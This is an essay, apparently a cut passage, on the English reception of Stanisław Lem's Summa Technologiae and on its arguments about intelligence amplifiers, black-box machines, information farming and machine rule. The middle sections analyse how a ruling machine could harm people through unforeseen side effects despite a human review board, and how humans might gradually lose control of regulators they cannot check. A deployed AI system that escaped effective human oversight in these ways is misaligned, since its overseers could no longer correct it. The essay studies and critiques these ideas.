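# The English-language reception of Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae since its 2013 translation

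## The book and its fifty years without an English edition

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a book of essays on the future of technology, in 1964. The first complete English translation, by the media theorist Joanna Zylinska, appeared in 2013. Since then, reviewers, science fiction scholars, journalists and writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on the *Summa*. Some of them present it as an early theory of superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

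Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lviv, then a Polish city. He trained as a doctor, though the Soviet occupation of 1939 and the German invasion of 1941, which his Jewish family narrowly escaped, interrupted his studies. English-speaking readers know him mainly for *Solaris* (1961), a novel about a living ocean that humans try and fail to understand. He wrote the Summa during the busiest period of his career, when he published seventeen books in the dozen years after 1956, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*.

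The Latin title plays on the *Summa Theologiae*, the great thirteenth-century compendium of Christian doctrine by Thomas Aquinas. How far to press the comparison is a matter of taste. The writer's official site, Lem.pl, describes the book as a secular edifice of knowledge meant to compete with Aquinas in universality. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, the fullest study of the Summa in English, is more sceptical. Aquinas subordinates every question, argument and counterargument to God, while Lem recognizes no absolute of any kind and writes in a loose, digressive form, so Majewski puts the title down to aesthetics and ambition. A look at the contents rather supports this. The eight chapters do not build a system, and they range very widely:

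1. In "Dilemmas" Lem explains why forecasts fail and what sort of forecast he will attempt anyway.
2. "Two Evolutions" compares biological evolution with the development of technology.
3. "Civilizations in the Universe" takes up the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and the puzzle of why astronomers see no trace of anyone else's engineering.
4. "Intelectronics" is about the engineering of machine intelligence (Lem's word for this is more often spelled "intellectronics"), including machines that might govern a society or come to hold religious beliefs.
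5. "Prolegomena to Omnipotence" deals with order, chaos and scientific models, and with how far engineers could learn to imitate natural processes.
6. "Phantomology" introduces phantomatics, Lem's word for what is now called virtual reality, along with ways of altering a personality by acting directly on the brain.
7. In "The Creation of Worlds" Lem proposes information farming, a way of growing knowledge automatically by a process modelled on biological evolution, and goes on to the construction of entire artificial worlds with inhabitants.
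8. "A Lampoon of Evolution" mocks nature as a shortsighted and wasteful designer and considers how people might rebuild their own bodies.

### Cybernetics and the thaw

Much of the vocabulary these subjects share comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field after the Greek word for a helmsman and published its founding book in 1948. It grew out of wartime seminars at Harvard, where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and doctors noticed that the same formulae described certain processes in calculating machines and in nervous systems. The central process was feedback, in which a system registers the result of one action and corrects the next, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Also in 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the Homeostat,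 which imitated how a living body keeps its balance when its surroundings change.

Homeostasis is a system's ability to keep itself stable while its surroundings change, and any system that does this is a homeostat. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem extends the idea from biology to history. Skeletons, wings, shells and the regulation of body temperature all made living things less dependent on their environment, and he regards technology as an artificial extension of the same tendency. A society stores grain against famine much as an animal stores fat. On this view, the history of civilization is a widening of the range of disturbances that people can survive.

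Cybernetics attracted Lem because it let him discuss a cell, a machine and a society in one language, though that language may not suit all three. Majewski notes that Wiener himself opposed applying cybernetics to the social sciences, and that when others did so, its precise mathematical terms soon became vague metaphors.

Cybernetics was politically dangerous in Poland until 1956. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 condemned it as a reactionary pseudoscience. Lem recalled in 1962 that eleven years earlier a panel considering his novel *The Magellan Nebula*, a harmless book for teenagers, had accused it of smuggling in cybernetics, although he had hidden the subject under the invented word "mechaneuristics". During the political thaw that followed Stalin's death, the official verdict was reversed within a few years. Translations of Wiener and Ashby appeared in Russian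 in the late 1950s and in Polish at the start of the 1960s.

In *Existential Technologies*, the media theorist Bogna Konior gives the thaw much of the credit for the Summa. She writes that Lem travelled to Moscow and talked with scientists such as the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who treated him as a peer. His Russian translators also helped him get English-language scientific books, which had become easier to obtain in the Soviet Union. The preface to the first edition partly supports this account, because Lem acknowledged in it how much he owed to Shklovsky's popular book on life in the universe, published in Moscow in 1962.

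Lem's interest in cybernetics must have begun before the thaw, since a panel had already found something to object to in 1951. He had learned English by working through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, in a seminar at Kraków's university. Its organizer, Mieczysław Choynowski, had written to institutions in the United States and Canada begging for books. Lem had also already published a book that drew heavily on cybernetics, *Dialogues*, in 1957. It seems that Lem found the central idea on his own and that the thaw gave him more to read, people to talk to, and permission to use the word "cybernetics" in print.

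### Editions, and what English readers had

The Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie released the *Summa* in 1964. The science writer Lee Billings reports in *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014) that Lem later said it "sank without a trace".

The book's publishing record suggests that it was not ignored. lem.wiki's *Summa Technologiae* page lists new Polish editions in 1967, 1974 and 1984, and a Russian translation from the Moscow publisher Mir in 1968, four years after the original. Hungarian followed in 1972, German in 1976, Serbo-Croatian in 1977, Latvian in 1987, Bulgarian in 1988 and Czech in 1995. English was the eighth language of translation. In *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* ("Summa technologiae found in translation"), the literary scholar Mariusz Leś (2015) also calls it not quite true that Lem's early non-fiction drew no response, and attributes that impression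 largely to Lem's own suggestions. The complaint of neglect is still partly justified, because Lem had pinned his hopes on scientific circles in the English-speaking world, and the book had no English edition for half a century.

After the first edition, Lem removed a chapter on art and technology. He expanded some of the other chapters in later editions and added an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", in 1984. The English edition includes neither the removed chapter nor the afterword.

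Before 2013, readers who knew only English could piece together part of the Summa. By 2004 Frank Prengel, a German software developer, had put a translation of the first chapter and of fragments from three others on the web. Peter Swirski, a Canadian literary scholar, independently translated some fragments. Swirski also published *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* in 1997. According to Yee's (1998) review of the same name, this slim volume contains an introduction to Lem, an interview from 1992, a written interview from 1994, a bibliography, and Lem's essay "Thirty Years Later", which looks back at the Summa and its predictions.

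The biophysicist Peter Butko wrote the first substantial guide to the whole book, an essay in a 2006 collection edited by Swirski. Butko read the Summa as a philosophical treatise on the evolution of life, consciousness and culture as much as of machines, and ranked it with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Specialists who wanted the full text had to read it in another language. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, an American scholar of science fiction, used a Hungarian version.

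About half of Lem's "Thirty Years Later" consists of excerpts from the Summa that he chose to show how well he had foreseen virtual reality. English readers could therefore read his full argument for the book's accuracy from 1997, but until the 2013 translation they had only parts of the book itself, some of them chosen to support that argument.

### Why it took so long

Leś first attributes the delay to politics and to the difficulty of keeping up scientific contacts across the Iron Curtain. These must have mattered in the 1960s, but they explain less and less of the delay after that. Insel, a West German house, published the German edition in 1976, and American publishers had no trouble acquiring Lem's fiction. His last novel, *Fiasco*, first appeared in German in 1986 and in English a year later. Communist rule in Poland ended in 1989, twenty-four years before the English translation of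 *Summa Technologiae* appeared.

The book's style is a more likely reason for the delay. Billings, in the Nautilus article, partly blames the book's obscurity on its dense, baroque prose and invented terminology, since Lem put many of his best points into parables, digressions and footnotes and had to coin names for fields that did not yet exist. Majewski adds that a writer can argue freely with hardly any references in a thirty-page essay, but over several hundred pages it becomes hard to tell what the author is trying to prove. Still, translators produced Russian, Hungarian and German editions. English also had Michael Kandel, an admired translator of Lem who had coped with stories full of invented words. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, Lem told Csicsery-Ronay (1986) that where something would not go into English, Kandel replaced it with an equivalent on a higher level of meaning.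 That method works for a comic robot fable but is riskier for a book of theory, and that risk may have put people off translating it.

Lem's position may also have discouraged publishers. He held no academic post and said himself that he was not a professional specialist in any of the disciplines the book touches. Majewski argues that specialists saw him as an amateur, and the science fiction label made matters worse because for years it kept critics from noticing the ideas at all. A publisher of Lem's novels probably had little reason to risk a long treatise, and a scientific press could not promote the book as the work of a professor.

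Intellectual fashion probably also delayed an English edition. Cybernetics was losing its standing as a science in the 1970s, as Lem was becoming better known in the West, and a treatise written in its vocabulary would have looked dated to an American editor in 1980. By 2013 media theorists were using that vocabulary again, and the English Summa appeared in a university press series on media theory.

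According to Leś, N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who has written a history of cybernetics, attributes the delay largely to Lem himself. She says he met a proposal to translate the book with bluster, doubting that American translators were equal to the task, and remarks drily that he seemed to be thinking of the sort of money Hollywood pays for a bestseller. Lem, however, told the Polish critic Stanisław Bereś how much it had upset him that nobody in the West apart from the Germans had dared to translate the book.

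The two stories can both be true, since Lem could have longed for a translation and still frightened off someone who proposed one. The dates fit Hayles's account reasonably well. Lem died in 2006, and the English edition carries a 2010 copyright notice in the names of his widow and son, Barbara and Tomasz Lem. But the anecdote concerns a single offer, and if publishers had been keen on the book, others would have made offers too. The most likely explanation is that the Summa did not clearly fit the English market as either literature or science, which left Lem with few chances at a translation, and his manner lost him at least one of them.

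### Lem on his own book

Lem made his own case for the Summa. In the written interview with Csicsery-Ronay, he called himself an "unwitting futurologist" who had started before others rushed into the field. He admitted that he got details wrong, but claimed to have understood the major developments of civilization rather well, including genetic engineering and computer science, when very intelligent people were laughing at his ideas as fairy stories.

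"Thirty Years Later", which first appeared in a Polish popular science magazine in 1991, makes the same claim at full length. Lem aimed it at the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, whose hostile review of November 1964 had treated phantomatics as fantasy and Lem as an ideologist of technocracy. That review had set the tone for a long Polish quarrel over the Summa. By 1991 phantomatic machines were on sale, and Lem described a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle so vivid that the passenger might need a real airsickness bag. He asked whether this was not enough to prove him right.

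In *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, the philosopher Paisley Livingston (1996) separates three claims that Lem ran together. The first is that there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that produces a perfect illusion, one its user could never recognize as artificial. No device can confirm or refute this. The second is that people will one day build such a machine, which only an actual example would confirm. The third and weakest is that machines will approximate the illusion for some of the senses, some of the time. The virtual reality equipment of 1991 confirmed at most the third claim. Everything unsettling in Lem's chapter depends on the second, because a person who can take off the helmet, or notice that the railing has no feel to it, knows which world is real.

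Livingston also points out that Lem had originally imagined stimulating the nerves directly rather than showing pictures to the eyes, and that Lem himself conceded two large gaps. The simulated scene had to be crudely simplified to keep up with the user's movements, and no program could sustain a conversation. Graphics have since improved enormously and chatbots now converse fluently, but headsets still work mainly through the eyes and ears, so Livingston's main objection stands. Lem himself came to a similar view. In an article he reprinted in 1996, he confessed to the sin of "triumphalism" and compared phantomatics to a new Mercedes and existing virtual reality to a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769.

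Lem was less guarded in conversation with Swirski in 1992. Prisco, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, quotes him calling the Summa "a remarkably successful book" because so much of it had come true. Lem explained this in "Thirty Years Later" by saying he had simply assumed biology would become a gold mine of ideas for engineers. This is a helpful account of the book's method, and it covers much more of the book than the helicopter does. But fulfilled predictions are a strange measure of the book's success, because Lem undertakes in the opening pages to follow possibilities "no matter how improbable their actualization". Hiroo Yamagata, in a reader's review on Lem.pl, calls it a pity that Lem later made so much of virtual reality, when most of the technology in the Summa is a thousand years off, if it ever comes.

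Lem had based the book's reputation on being first, and he took it badly when others were rewarded for similar ideas. Leś gives two cases. In 1991 Lem openly resented the large advance that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received for a book about virtual reality. Later he criticized George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of the idea that machines evolve, as decent work but thirty years behind his own. Leś replies that Dyson's book develops an idea from an essay Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, and that by the same reckoning Butler was a hundred years ahead of Lem. Livingston similarly traces phantomatics back through earlier fiction to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave.

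What might be called a precursor reading values an old text for anticipating a later idea, but an even older text has usually anticipated it too. Such a reading is also weak evidence of influence. Leś mentions Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), an American bestseller that is closer to Lem's views on nature and technology than Dyson's book is. Kelly refers once to a story by Lem and never to the Summa.

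Konior quotes a much humbler verdict, in which Lem calls the Summa a dreadful text "full of showing off", as though he sheepishly knew he had taken on too much. The words come from a letter Lem wrote when the book came out, which Konior paraphrases in a note. In it Lem offers a friend a copy and begs to be told honestly whether the friend means to chew through all this cybernetic theory or only to put it on a shelf as a token of their friendship. Lem is clowning here, so the letter is weak evidence that he really doubted the book. In a serious interview with Bereś, he said the Summa was the only one of his discursive books he was satisfied with. The letter is better evidence that in 1964 he thought he was giving people a heavy book of theory that most of them would not finish. His talk of successful prediction dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when he had machines to point to.

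## What the book says about machines more intelligent than people

Lem's argument about thinking machines in *Summa Technologiae* begins with a shortage of scientists. Most of it is in chapter 4, "Intelectronics", and the rest is in the section "Information Farming" in chapter 7. Lem argues that technology keeps a civilization stable while its surroundings change, but that this requires more and more knowledge, and human minds can produce and absorb only so much. When a civilization reaches that limit, it has to slow down, specialise, or find a way to automate thinking. Lem presents machines more intelligent than people as one way to automate it, though he is much less sure of them than of the shortage.

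### Running out of scientists

Lem explains the need for new knowledge mainly through energy. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he says, people would probably not have had atomic power by the middle of the twentieth, because developing it took enormous amounts of power. A civilization therefore has to learn to use its next source of energy before it exhausts the current one. Technology also creates new things to regulate. A medieval city needed only food and water, but a power failure in Manhattan stopped the lifts and the subway trains.

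Lem gives the growth figures in two consecutive sections, "Return to Earth" and "A Megabyte Bomb". In his notes he cites *Science since Babylon*, by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, as one source. Lem writes that the number of scientific journals has doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. He puts the current number at about 100,000 and says it will reach a million in 2000 at the same pace. These figures are not quite consistent, because a tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, or about fifty years. There would be a million journals in 2000 only if the count of 100,000 dated from about 1950.

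The number of scientists doubles every ten years, and Lem says that at this pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. That is too soon, because five doublings multiply the number by only 32, so at least one person in 32 would have had to be a scientist already. If the share were a more realistic one in a thousand, it would take ten doublings, or a century. The mistake does little harm to the argument, though, because at this rate a thirtyfold error in the starting number moves the date by only about fifty years.

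The number of discoveries doubles every thirty years, while the number of scientists rises eightfold, so each scientist makes on average a quarter as many discoveries as before. A civilization in this position has to keep recruiting scientists to maintain its accustomed rate of discovery, and eventually it runs out of recruits. Lem expected scientific growth to start slowing within thirty to seventy years, between the mid-1990s and the mid-2030s. He calls everything he goes on to say about remedies "pure fiction" and says that only the slowdown is not.

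Lem uses information theory to describe the limit on science. He treats science as a channel of limited capacity that carries information from the world to a civilization. Each new scientist widens the channel a little but also finds new problems, which require more scientists. When no more people are available, more information arrives than science can take in. Lem calls this the information barrier, or a "megabyte bomb".

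Lem considers the objection that science could carry on at a steady pace, with planners sending experts where they are most useful. He answers that nobody knows in advance which research will pay off, and he compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. A group that buys every ticket wins every prize, but one that buys half of them may win nothing. The arithmetic doesn't support this, since half the tickets in a fair lottery would almost certainly win about half the prizes. The comparison works better if the tickets stand for whole fields of research, because one neglected field may hold a great many prizes. Lem thinks any trouble would be delayed, because existing theory could sustain technology for another hundred years or so.

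He then imagines the civilization as a player in a game against nature, which it can lose, draw or win. It loses if it specialises, giving up one line of research after another. It may have to limit births or the choice of profession, and after several centuries it may find that it can protect itself from its own star but not from epidemics. A draw means retreating into an artificial world, "a world within a world", which produces its own information and has no direct connection with nature outside.

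To win, a civilization must remove the limit on the channel. Lem says an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number cannot grow forever either. He sees two more promising routes. One is to build ever greater intelligence amplifiers, which "would quickly leave scientists behind". The other is to extract information from nature without passing it through any brain, human or electronic. He admits that the three outcomes do not cover every possibility, but insists that a civilization can neither win nor draw without cybernetics.

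### The intelligence amplifier and the black box

Before describing the amplifier, Lem dismisses the idea of building an artificial person, which he calls the medieval myth of the homunculus. He says engineers will certainly be able to build an indistinguishable copy of a living brain one day, but nobody will do it, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold but have more useful work to do. He wants a technology for systems of any complexity, including the human body, which people could then control in a new way. This fits Majewski's reading of the book as a utopian project in which humanity no longer leaves its biological development to chance.

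Lem takes the idea of an intelligence amplifier from Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat, and cites his *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The amplifier would multiply a person's intellectual power the way a crane or a digger multiplies muscular power while the person steers. Lem puts the average intelligence quotient at 100 to 110 and the rarest human scores at 180 to 190. Multiplying the average by as much as industrial machinery multiplies a worker's strength gives 10,000. This figure is only a manner of speaking, since IQ scores compare people with other people and no test could define a score of 10,000. Still, Lem thinks such an amplifier is as possible as a machine a hundred times stronger than a man. He saw little chance of anyone building one soon, because cyberneticists were busy designing control systems for automatic factories.

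A builder who wants a machine cleverer than himself cannot write a complete program for it, because the program would already set the limits of the machine's intelligence. Lem compares the attempt to lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet. He proposes doing without the complete program. When a person jumps over a ditch, for example, his nervous system solves the problem without his first working out the local force of gravity and the strength of his muscles, and he could not write down the solution.

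One experiment suggested to Lem that engineers might work in the same way. Researchers put powdered iron into an aquarium of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and the ciliates swallowed some of it with their food. A magnet outside the tank then influenced how they moved. With the magnetic field as input and the ciliates' behaviour as output, the researchers had built a controllable system from parts that nobody could have diagrammed. The system had no use, and Lem concedes that such trials had led to no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach.

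A black box is a system that people use and regulate through its inputs and outputs without knowing what happens inside. In Lem's account, people once understood both what a hammer did and how it was made. In an industrial society, no single person understands every device, but someone understands each one. Cybernetics could produce machines whose workings nobody understands.

Lem gives two reasons for this ignorance. In the section "The Black Box" he says that the designer will not know how the machine turns inputs into outputs, mainly because he will have no need to. A few pages later, when he puts such a machine in charge of an economy, he says that nobody *can* know. The difference matters because people who merely have not looked inside can do so when something goes wrong. Lem supports the stronger claim by arguing that very complex systems have no algorithm, by which he means something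 that settles every step in advance. A society, for example, may behave differently when the same situation recurs. This shows that such a system is hard to predict, but not that nobody could find out anything useful about how it works.

Lem offers the reader's body and brain as proof that black boxes can exist, since people operate both quite well without knowing how they work. He has no method for building one. Evolution took billions of years to produce them, and engineers cannot wait that long. He writes that "we are halfway there!" because the task is known to be solvable, and suggests trying biochemistry, living cells and the molecular engineering of solids.

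Ashby's own amplifier was more modest than the score of 10,000 suggests. It would start from random variety and select what was useful. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the binomial theorem in binary code several hundred thousand times a second, so useful ideas are easy to generate and only selecting them is hard. Lem objects that selection helps someone who faces a choice of paths, but not someone who must first guess that a path exists. He concludes that Ashby's machine would not be even a first approximation to an automated scientist. He keeps Ashby's general idea of amplifying intelligence and his law of requisite variety, the principle that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system.

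### Rule by machine

Lem thought that the most likely form for Ashby's amplifier was a machine that manages things. He begins with the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who had proposed a steel mill that would run itself like a living organism. Its "brain" would keep production steady through changes in wages, the price of coal and the demand for steel. But an organism's only standard is its own survival, so Lem asks whether the mill should be allowed to devour its competitors. Beer had put a board of owners above the brain to settle such matters. Lem thinks the problem remains, because the brain already makes moral decisions whenever it lays off workers or cuts their pay. If it has to refer every such decision to the board, it no longer regulates itself, but without that check it might bankrupt every rival and wreck a national economy simply by "performing its set task too well."

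An obvious remedy is a higher machine that regulates the others and whose program includes labour law, fair competition and full employment. Lem tests this idea with a long example in "The Dangers of Electrocracy". The machine's task is to keep the standard of living high and stable, and it predicts that population growth will soon lower that standard. It also receives information about a harmless chemical that limits women's fertility to several days a year. The efficient course is to add the chemical secretly to the drinking water.

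Lem imagines that the designers have programmed the machine to publish its plans and given a human advisory board the power to stop it, which the board uses. The machine keeps looking for statistical connections, and it finds and reports that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility and raise no objection, so the machine promotes the medicine by every available means. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with another mutation, which is caused by a remedy for baldness. The tests missed the effect because the animals had not taken that remedy. The birth rate falls, although the machine has concealed nothing, because it had no information about genes.

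The example is contrived, and Lem admits that it is crude. He supports it with the case of thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused severe birth defects. A more suspicious board might also have trusted the statistics over the animal tests. But it would have to be equally suspicious of millions of other correlations, and if it used the brake every time, the machine would regulate nothing. Lem also imagines that a century of rising living standards might bring a short tail to every sixth newborn, or a slow decline in the general level of intelligence, since intelligent people are harder to regulate. No list of rules written in advance could exclude every such result.

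In the next section, "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem concludes that "any form of social homeostasis that uses a 'ruling machine' is undesirable". He has other reasons besides the danger of unforeseen harm. A regulator can choose only among the states that a society is capable of, so if private ownership, for example, cannot be changed, it may be able to keep order only by force. Lem compares the resulting stability to that of a collapsing building held together with iron clamps. People also want to understand their society as a whole, whereas the parts of a machine need only the information for their own job. Finally, a society's goals change, so a regulator's goals may match them at the start and conflict with them later.

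Lem does not object to using machines for particular economic and administrative tasks, or to modelling a society on a computer to learn how it behaves, but he says the decisions "should always remain in human hands".

### The gnostic machine and the loss of control

At the end of chapter 4, in "Doubts and Antinomies", Lem argues that people may not be able to keep to this. The English text of the section cites a chess experiment reported in 1966, so he must have revised it after the first edition. He first asks whether machine thinking can exceed human intellectual capacity, and concludes that it very probably can. Humans took shape about a million years ago under a fairly small number of pressures, and he sees no reason why they should be the cleverest thing possible.

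Lem rejects the reassuring view that machines will be ahead of people as a mathematics teacher is ahead of the class. On that view, people could keep control of a machine by following what it does, just as children can follow Euclid's geometry though they could not have invented it. Lem objects that the teacher did not invent geometry either, so the comparison does not show that people could follow a machine that produces new theories.

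Lem calls such a machine a gnostic machine. It is meant for systems with too many variables for existing science. A physicist can study atoms and largely ignore everything else, but a theory of society has to allow for the fact that sometimes individuals and sometimes masses decide what happens. The machine might deliver such a theory as a system of equations. To use it, people would have to learn its language, and Lem doubts that they could. The equations might be too long to hold in the mind. He compares people in this position to someone reading a complete chemical description of a bacterium, which would divide hundreds of times before the reader finished.

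The machine could produce a simplified version of the theory, as a physicist does for a popular audience. But each simplification loses part of the theory, and Lem fears that even the simplified versions would be too hard. He recalls the tale of a king eager for knowledge. The king's sage brings him a library on a train of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, but even these are too much for him.

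When people cannot check a machine's work, this is mainly a disappointment if the machine produces scientific theories, but it is a problem of control if the machine manages an economy. Lem imagines computers that coordinate production and research in each country or continent, with a planetary coordinator above them and a board of people to check its decisions. The board cannot do the calculations itself, so it uses its own machines. These may give different answers from the coordinator even when neither is faulty, because complex decisions involve weighing conflicting needs, and two probabilistic machines will weigh them differently. The board then has no basis for choosing between the answers, so its choice is no better than a coin toss.

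Lem argues that there is no point in building the coordinator if it can handle no more variables than a person can, and that if it can handle more, no person can check its results. This dilemma may be too simple, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. For example, anyone can confirm that a large number has been factorised correctly by multiplying the factors. People could also come to trust a theory whose predictions kept coming true, even if nobody could read it. The dilemma is strongest for economic planning, the case Lem has in mind, because a society tries only one plan at a time and never sees what the rejected plan would have done.

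Lem considers a law against building coordinators whose results people cannot assess, and calls the idea "pure fiction". He thinks so because, by a principle he shares with Ashby, a more complex economy needs more complex regulators, and sooner or later some that are more complex than a human brain. He assumes that people would not accept a simpler, less productive economy to keep control. He may well be right, but this is a claim about politics that nothing in cybernetics establishes.

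In Lem's account, people lose control gradually and almost painlessly. Systems that they brought in to oversee a few especially complicated processes come to regulate almost all of social life. This could happen even if the machines had no power to command. Lem says people could keep the final decision forever and find, each time they overruled the machine, that its advice would have been better. After several painful lessons, humanity might become like a well-behaved child who always listens. This doesn't contradict his condemnation of ruling machines in "Cybernetics and Sociology", since a thing can be both undesirable and hard to avoid. But in that section Lem writes as though societies can simply refuse to be ruled by machines, and by the end of the chapter he no longer seems to believe it.

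### Goals, consciousness and self-improvement

Lem flatly denies that thinking machines will revolt, and he regards the fear that they will as the old belief in the devil in a new form. The machines he imagines regulating the economy persistently pursue the goals their designers gave them, without egoism or a desire for power. If the board stops the population-controlling machine two or three times, he expects it to develop a new strategy, such as encouraging late marriage or making small families financially advantageous. In his account, harm comes when a machine pursues a goal that looked reasonable when people set it.

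Lem says that machines past a certain threshold of complexity might begin to show a personality, though one quite unlike a human being's. In a passage on religious belief, he also proposes experimental systems that would program themselves and change their own goals, which he describes as the cybernetic equivalent of free will. He treats these machines as subjects for study and does not put them in charge of anything. In "Small Robots", a much later essay that Zylinska quotes in her notes, he says that machines with a will of their own might begin to resist people, a claim that Chapter 4 of the Summa does not make.

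Lem is more open-minded about consciousness than many of his successors. He says it is not a technical problem, because an engineer wants to know only whether a machine works. But consciousness might still arise by accident, and scrapping an old machine would then mean destroying a person. To test for consciousness, he turns to the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell from the answers alone whether they come from a human or a machine.

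As a test case, Lem imagines a gramophone the size of a planet, with a hundred trillion recorded answers. It laughs when the questioner tells it a joke, but it cannot later repeat the joke in its own words, because its designer would have had to record whole conversations in advance. The designer adds memory, then the ability to recognise the same question in different words, and after ten thousand models he has an ordinary intelligent machine. Nobody can say which model was the first to be conscious, so Lem concludes that consciousness must come in degrees. His argument about control applies equally to machines with no inner life.

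Lem's machines improve only in limited ways. The economic regulator learns from its mistakes, and the management systems extend their reach "in the course of their own evolution", but in the gramophone story a human designer builds all ten thousand models. Neither chapter 4 nor the account of information farming describes an intelligent machine that designs a more intelligent one, which then designs another. Lem expects amplifiers to surpass scientists quickly, but he does not say that they would then accelerate their own development.

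Lem does not use the word "singularity" in its modern sense in chapter 4, in "Information Farming" or in the book's conclusion. (Zylinska's introduction does mention humanity's "singularity", meaning its uniqueness.) A singularity is usually the end point of accelerating growth, whereas Lem says that exponential growth is normally a brief phase, and he starts from the prospect that the growth of science will soon slow down. A civilization that broke through the information barrier would presumably speed up again, but he does not estimate how fast or treat the breakthrough as inevitable.

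### Information farming

In chapter 7, Lem considers "an electronic superman" as a way of automating science but advises against it, preferring a route that involves no intelligent machine. He argues that the brain is a poor model for this purpose. It regulates hundreds or perhaps thousands of variables in the body, so a skier on a slalom course processes far more information than a mathematician does in the same time. But people can't apply that capacity to a theory, where they manage only a few variables at once.

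Computers do not make a blind search for theories practical. Lem says that a machine performing a million operations a second can go through all the values of five variables in two hours, but that six variables would take thirty thousand such machines several dozen years. One more variable should not make so great a difference, so the figures seem to describe the number of possible rules connecting variables that are each either true or false. Five such variables have 2⁵, or 32, combinations. A rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion, which one machine could list in a little over an hour. Six variables have 64 combinations and therefore 2⁶⁴ rules, which would take thirty thousand machines about twenty years. On this reading Lem's numbers are roughly right, and they show how quickly the search becomes impossible as variables are added.

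Natural processes get results without any such search. A fertilised egg grows into an animal, although a full chemical account of its growth would not fit on all the land and sea of the Earth. Lem suggests growing theories in a similar way, from molecules that carry information. The farm would work roughly like this:

1. Scientists choose a phenomenon and decide, by ordinary methods, which of its variables seem to matter.
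2. Chemists supply several trillion large molecules that develop over time, and whose development starts out in step with the phenomenon.
3. A device that Lem calls a sieve measures the phenomenon and encodes its actual state in other molecules. Where a developing molecule has predicted that state correctly, the two fit together and settle out, much as antibodies bind to antigens. The successful molecules go on to the next sieve, and the farm eliminates the rest.
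4. After many rounds, the survivors are working models of the phenomenon. The farm does the same for every other phenomenon of the same class, of which Lem imagines seven hundred million.
5. A second generation of molecules then models the first, with different molecules leaving out different variables. Those that still predict correctly have left out only what did not matter, and if they all end up with practically the same structure, that structure is a theory of the whole class.

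The farm can then use these theories as raw material to grow more general ones. In biological evolution, the organism best adapted to its environment survives; on the farm, the molecule that best represents its environment does. Lem contrasts this with Ashby's plan, which starts with as much variety as possible and filters it, while his own starts with less and lets it develop. The farm would have to start with less, because several trillion molecules are very few compared with the 2⁶⁴ possible rules for just six variables. It depends on a good start, which requires chemists to find molecules that change in step with a planet's orbit or a national economy. Lem has no idea how they would do this, and compares himself to a man who taught dragon fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

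Lem says that people could translate the farm's theories into a language they understand, which is surprising after the fable of the king and the camels. Perhaps the farm would discard enough variables to leave a short theory. That might work for the motion of a few planets, but a theory of society would presumably need most of its variables, and he does not return to the difficulty.

In the book's conclusion, dated August 1966, Lem defends his choice of chromosomes over brains as the model. He says chromosomes pack more information into less matter and work faster and more reliably. At fertilisation, two partly different "hypotheses" about a future organism combine into a single result, whereas two scientists cannot merge their brains, and much of each brain is busy running a body. From an alphabet of twenty amino acids, the language of heredity has produced viruses, termites, hummingbirds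 and forests. It has equipped living things for the ocean floor and the mountain top without understanding anything, and Lem writes that "its lack of intelligence is much more productive than our wisdom". In the book's last sentence, he says it makes sense to learn such a language "because it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only ..."

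## The 2013 translation and its first reviews

In 2009 the American media theorist Mark Poster and the University of Minnesota Press asked Joanna Zylinska to consider translating the Summa. Zylinska worked at Goldsmiths, University of London, and had translated academic texts before she became a scholar. She accepted with some trepidation. Lem used to tell a story about a young woman who wanted to translate the book and had to give up. Zylinska writes in her introduction that the story only spurred her on.

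The translation was volume 40 of Electronic Mediations, a series on media theory that Mark Poster edited with N. Katherine Hayles and Samuel Weber. Other volumes in the series deal with digital archives, videogames and noise in communication channels, and three are by the philosopher Vilém Flusser. Publication in the series was likely to bring the Summa to the attention of media theorists, but probably not of computer scientists.

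Zylinska translated the 1974 edition, which she considers the most mature. She calls it the fourth edition, counting two printings in 1964 and one in 1967. Leś calls the expanded 1984 edition, which has Lem's afterword, the fourth.

*The Art of Conjecturing*, a review in The New Inquiry, points out that the translation's notes do not show what Lem changed between editions, so English readers cannot follow his revisions. This matters because many readers value the Summa for how early Lem had its ideas. Anyone who uses the English text to credit him with an idea "in 1964" may be quoting something he added in 1967 or 1974.

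### Zylinska's introduction

Zylinska's introduction is mainly about evolution, which its title calls "Not All that Great". In her account, Lem sees biological evolution as an unplanned process without much merit. It moved in jumps, ran into blind alleys, and did not have human beings as its goal. She notes that Lem wrote this more than two decades before the biologist Richard Dawkins described evolution as a blind watchmaker. Lem also does not mourn the natural human body as technology changes it beyond recognition, because he thinks its unity was always temporary and partly a fiction.

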